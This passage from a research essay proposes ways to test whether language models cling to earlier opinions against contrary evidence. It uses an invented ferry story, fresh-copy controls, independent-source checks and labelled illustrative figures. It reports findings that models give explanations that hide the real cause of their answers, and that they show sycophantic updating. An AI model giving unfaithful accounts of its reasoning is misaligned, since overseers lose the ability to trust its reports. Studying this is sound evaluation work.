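Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi put each puzzle to each model ten times and often got different answers. A thousand runs of one model can estimate that model's average precisely, but they don't count as a thousand participants. They can't show how models differ, just as a thousand interviews with one patient can't show how patients differ. Even separate models may not be independent. Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a few pre-trained ones.

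In a test of commitment, the subject is the model together with everything it has read and written so far. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten options. Its later answers were spread across all ten, because nothing in the transcript distinguished one choice from another. When the transcript contained a particular secret choice, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. So a model that forms an opinion during a conversation carries it forward in the conversation's text.

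A tester can therefore copy a subject, delete one answer from its past and run both versions.

### Reasons that may not be the cause

The excuse a model gives for a belief may not be what keeps the belief in place. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had settled on a particular wrong answer. This raised the rate at which three models chose that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested gave the added sentence as the reason in at most 1.8% of items, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

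These were after-the-fact explanations rather than chains of thought, so they are most directly relevant to the clinical interview. A model's reports about itself can also depend on the wording of its context. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task and a useless tool described as relieving strain. After using the tool, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on a 7-point scale, although they were no closer to finishing.

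A tester can still treat a model's excuse as a guess about why the evidence didn't change its belief, and check the guess by supplying evidence that the excuse doesn't cover. The tester observes whether the belief changes, so the check doesn't depend on the model describing its own reasoning accurately.

### A proposed design

A proposed test would combine controls from several studies and use newly written stories. In one story, a ferry leaves an hour late. Passengers saw smoke near the funnel, so the model's initial explanation is that the engine probably failed. The model then receives the crew's log, which records that the engine passed its check that morning and that the ferry waited for passengers from a late train.

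Each story comes in several versions:

- In the warranted change, the log refutes the engine explanation, as above.
- In the mirrored version, the model has started out believing in the late train, and the log says that the train was on time and mechanics spent the hour repairing the engine. A model that simply likes stories about engines would fail only the first version, which also exposes the kind of preference for "yes" that DeReLab can't rule out.
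- In the warranted hold, the model believes in the engine, and the log mentions a late train but also an hour of repairs. The engine explanation should survive.

A tester can let the model form its first opinion naturally or write one into its earlier turn. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) used the second method with 22 open models. The experiment wrote either "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked a different question about chess. The two conversations differed in a single token, so only that token could have caused a difference in the next answer. In every model, removing one internal direction left at most 17% of the effect. The experiment did not include contrary evidence, but a tester with access to a model's internals could repeat the ferry story with that direction removed. Any resistance to the evidence that came from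 the earlier answer should then mostly disappear.

Written opinions can be mirrored exactly, but a model may not treat them as its own. Natural opinions avoid that problem but can't be matched as closely, so using both would be sensible.

### The fresh copy

The most important control is a fresh copy of the model that reads all the evidence without having answered before. Kumaran and colleagues came close to this when they hid Gemma's first answer. They also included a condition that hid the first answer and gave no advice, so any change in the model's answer could only come from randomness or small differences in the prompt. A tester needs that baseline too, to distinguish a change of belief from ordinary noise.

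The fresh copy should receive the facts in the same sequence of messages as the committed model, with only the requests for an opinion and the replies left out. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of having answered with the effect of the format. Samanta and colleagues found that the smaller models among their seven could give visibly different estimates depending on whether coin flips arrived one at a time in a conversation or all together.

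Here are invented results for three models. Each figure is the probability the model gives to the engine explanation after reading everything.

| Model | Warranted change, committed | Warranted change, fresh copy | Warranted hold, committed | Warranted hold, fresh copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 90% | 85% |
| B | 60% | 58% | 62% | 60% |
| C | 18% | 20% | 45% | 85% |

Models A and B both assign a 60% probability to a refuted explanation, so an ordinary BADE score would not distinguish them. But a fresh copy of A, which has not committed to the explanation, assigns it only 20%, so 40 points come from commitment. A fresh copy of B assigns it 58%, so B's problem is weak reasoning. Model C does very well when the evidence warrants a change of opinion, and its tendency to drop opinions too easily shows up only when it should hold them.

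*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of blaming every failure on a missing ability, when something unrelated to the ability may have caused it. The fresh copy guards against a related mistake, mistaking a failure of understanding for stubbornness. A model that gives 50% to everything would also correctly end up next to B. A model that never changes its estimates, which the Martingale Score doesn't distinguish from a perfect reasoner, would end up next to A.

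Suppose single runs of a model vary with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 50 runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/50) = 5 points. A's gap of 40 is far too large to be chance, but B's true gap could easily be zero, since we measured only 2. More runs would make the estimate more precise only for this ferry story. To find out whether A usually behaves this way, we would need many different stories.

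A serious limitation of using a fresh copy is that it removes only opinions formed during the conversation, not beliefs from training. A fresh copy of Gemini 3 would presumably have rejected Karpathy's articles too, giving 60% and 58% and looking like a weak reasoner. To catch this, the tester can write the same dispute about an invented subject, such as a traveller working out the year in a fictional kingdom's calendar. If the model handles that correctly but still insists the real year is 2024, weak reasoning isn't the explanation.

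### The independent source

Model A's 40 points still have two possible explanations. The model may be protecting its first answer, or giving that answer may have made it more suspicious of the crew, who would have a reason to hide a breakdown. To distinguish them, the tester supplies the same fact from the railway company, whose staff recorded that the ferry waited for their passengers.

If A's estimate drops from 60% to 25%, its doubt was about the source. If the estimate stays at 55% and its answer now suggests that the railway is covering for the ferry company, its reasoning is self-sealing, because it has replaced one excuse with another that could also explain away the next record. If the estimate stays at 55% and A gives no reason, A is inflexible, but the tester can't tell why.

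Any extra message might lower the figure somewhat, even a worthless one. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told two models about a predictor that was right 25% of the time on four-option questions, which is no better than chance. Both shifted substantially towards its answer. They did so even when its stated accuracy was 0%, which should have ruled that answer out. Repetition can also have an effect of its own. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding that models prefer institutional sources to individuals until someone repeats the less credible claim several times. The ferry story therefore needs two more conditions, again with invented figures:

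| Extra message | If A distrusted the crew | If A's reasoning is self-sealing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| The crew repeats its log entry | 56% | 57% |
| A stranger guesses that the ferry waited | 54% | 55% |
| The railway's records show that it waited | 25% | 55% |

The railway's records have far more effect than a repeat or a guess in the middle column, but no more effect than the stranger in the right-hand column.

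A and its fresh copy are hard to compare in percentage points, because a belief that starts at 20% can't fall by 35 points. Comparing odds avoids this problem. Suppose the railway's records take the fresh copy from 20% to 5%, which divides its odds by 4.75. If they take A, the committed model, from 60% to 25%, they divide its odds by 4.5, so A gave the records almost the same weight as the fresh copy did. If they take A only from 60% to 55%, they divide its odds by 1.23. On the logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, that is 13% of the weight the fresh copy gave them.

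This comparison also helps avoid mistaking a model that gives little weight to independence in general for a self-sealing one. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied whether the reports came from independent evidence. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time the researchers swapped the sources' track records, so it may have relied on those instead. If such a model stayed at 55% after reading the railway's records, the cause could be how it weighs sources in general, in which case its fresh copy would barely move either.

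Asking the model whether it knows that the railway is independent wouldn't settle the matter. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly all the stronger models could say which source had the better track record, yet swapping the track records changed their choices by anywhere from 0 to 100 points. But when a trusted record settled the question, 11 of the 13 models were right at least 96% of the time. A tester could end the ferry story with such a record, and a model that also rejected it would be unusual.

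All the evidence has to reach the model through the same channel. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models are particularly influenced by information presented as the official result of a lookup tool. If the crew's log arrived as pasted text and the railway's records as a tool result, a drop to 25% might only reflect the greater influence of tool results. It would also help to present the railway's records first in half the runs.

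### Checking the design on known positives

A tester should first try the design on more than one kind of known positive:

| Model prepared by the researchers | Result the test should give |
|---|---|
| Trained on a falsehood and on claims that people forge evidence against it | Keeps the falsehood and finds excuses for each source |
| Trained on the falsehood alone | Gives it up when good evidence arrives |
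| Too small for the stories, or with its reasoning switched off | Does badly both committed and fresh |
| Trained to agree with the latest message | Fails the warranted holds |

If the test can't tell the first two apart, it detects false beliefs rather than self-sealing reasoning. Because these beliefs come from training, the comparison must use the untrained version of the model, not just a fresh copy.

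Even a test that gives all four results could miss faults that arise in ordinary training.

### One trait or several

Suppose a tester has measured the commitment gap for many models on the ferry stories, and comparable gaps on a support-withdrawal task and a forecasting task. If inflexibility is a single trait, models with a large gap on one task should tend to have large gaps on the others. But such correlations are much weaker evidence of a single trait in models than in people, because almost everything correlates with a model's size and training.

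Hou and colleagues found that their models' scores on the 13 tasks shared a main dimension closely tied to model size. Grouping the tasks by psychological theory, such as memory or self-control, predicted scores no more reliably than grouping them at random. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that the statistical methods psychologists use to model human abilities don't account for a language model's size, so the "ability" they extract from benchmark scores is often just size. Questionnaires have a similar problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that 67% of the subscale pairs it checked were too strongly correlated in models to count as distinct, compared with 33% in people.

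Holding capability fixed can make an impressive correlation vanish. Suppose two gaps correlate at 0.50, and each correlates at −0.70 with general capability. The correlation that remains is

(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.02

If each gap correlated with capability at only −0.30, the remaining correlation would be 0.45, and the case for a shared trait would be much stronger.

| Comparison across models | Supports a single trait | Counts against it |
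|---|---|---|
| Gaps on tasks with different formats, capability held fixed | Clearly positive | Near zero, although each gap is reliable |
| Gap on the ferry stories and a general preference for "yes" or high ratings | Near zero | As strong as the link between the two gaps |
| Keeping refuted conclusions and abandoning supported ones | Negative | Positive, which suggests noise or weak reasoning |
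| Gap on the stories and resistance to evidence in real tasks | Positive | Zero or negative |

The last row matters most because inflexibility tests could agree with each other and still fail to match behaviour, as happened with Jung and colleagues' questionnaires.

A low correlation between gaps doesn't rule out a single trait until the tester knows how reliable each gap is. Subtracting one noisy score from another gives a noisier one, and if only half the variation in each gap is real, a true correlation of 0.80 will show up as 0.40. Splitting the stories into two halves and comparing the gaps from each would show how reliable the gaps are. The tasks also need separate stories and separate fresh copies, because two gaps calculated from the same fresh-copy score will correlate automatically.

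The small number of independent models is another limit. Hou and colleagues' 54 models came from 23 families. If we treat each family as one independent case, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.76, so the shared trait could be strong or almost absent.

There may well be no single trait to measure. The same patients changed their beliefs too much in response to coloured fish and too little in response to facts about a story, and models have shown similar contradictions. If there is no single trait, testers would have to report separate results for each kind of evidence and each kind of belief. Bose planned to summarise each psychological effect in a single score, but dropped the score because it hid differences in kind between the effects.
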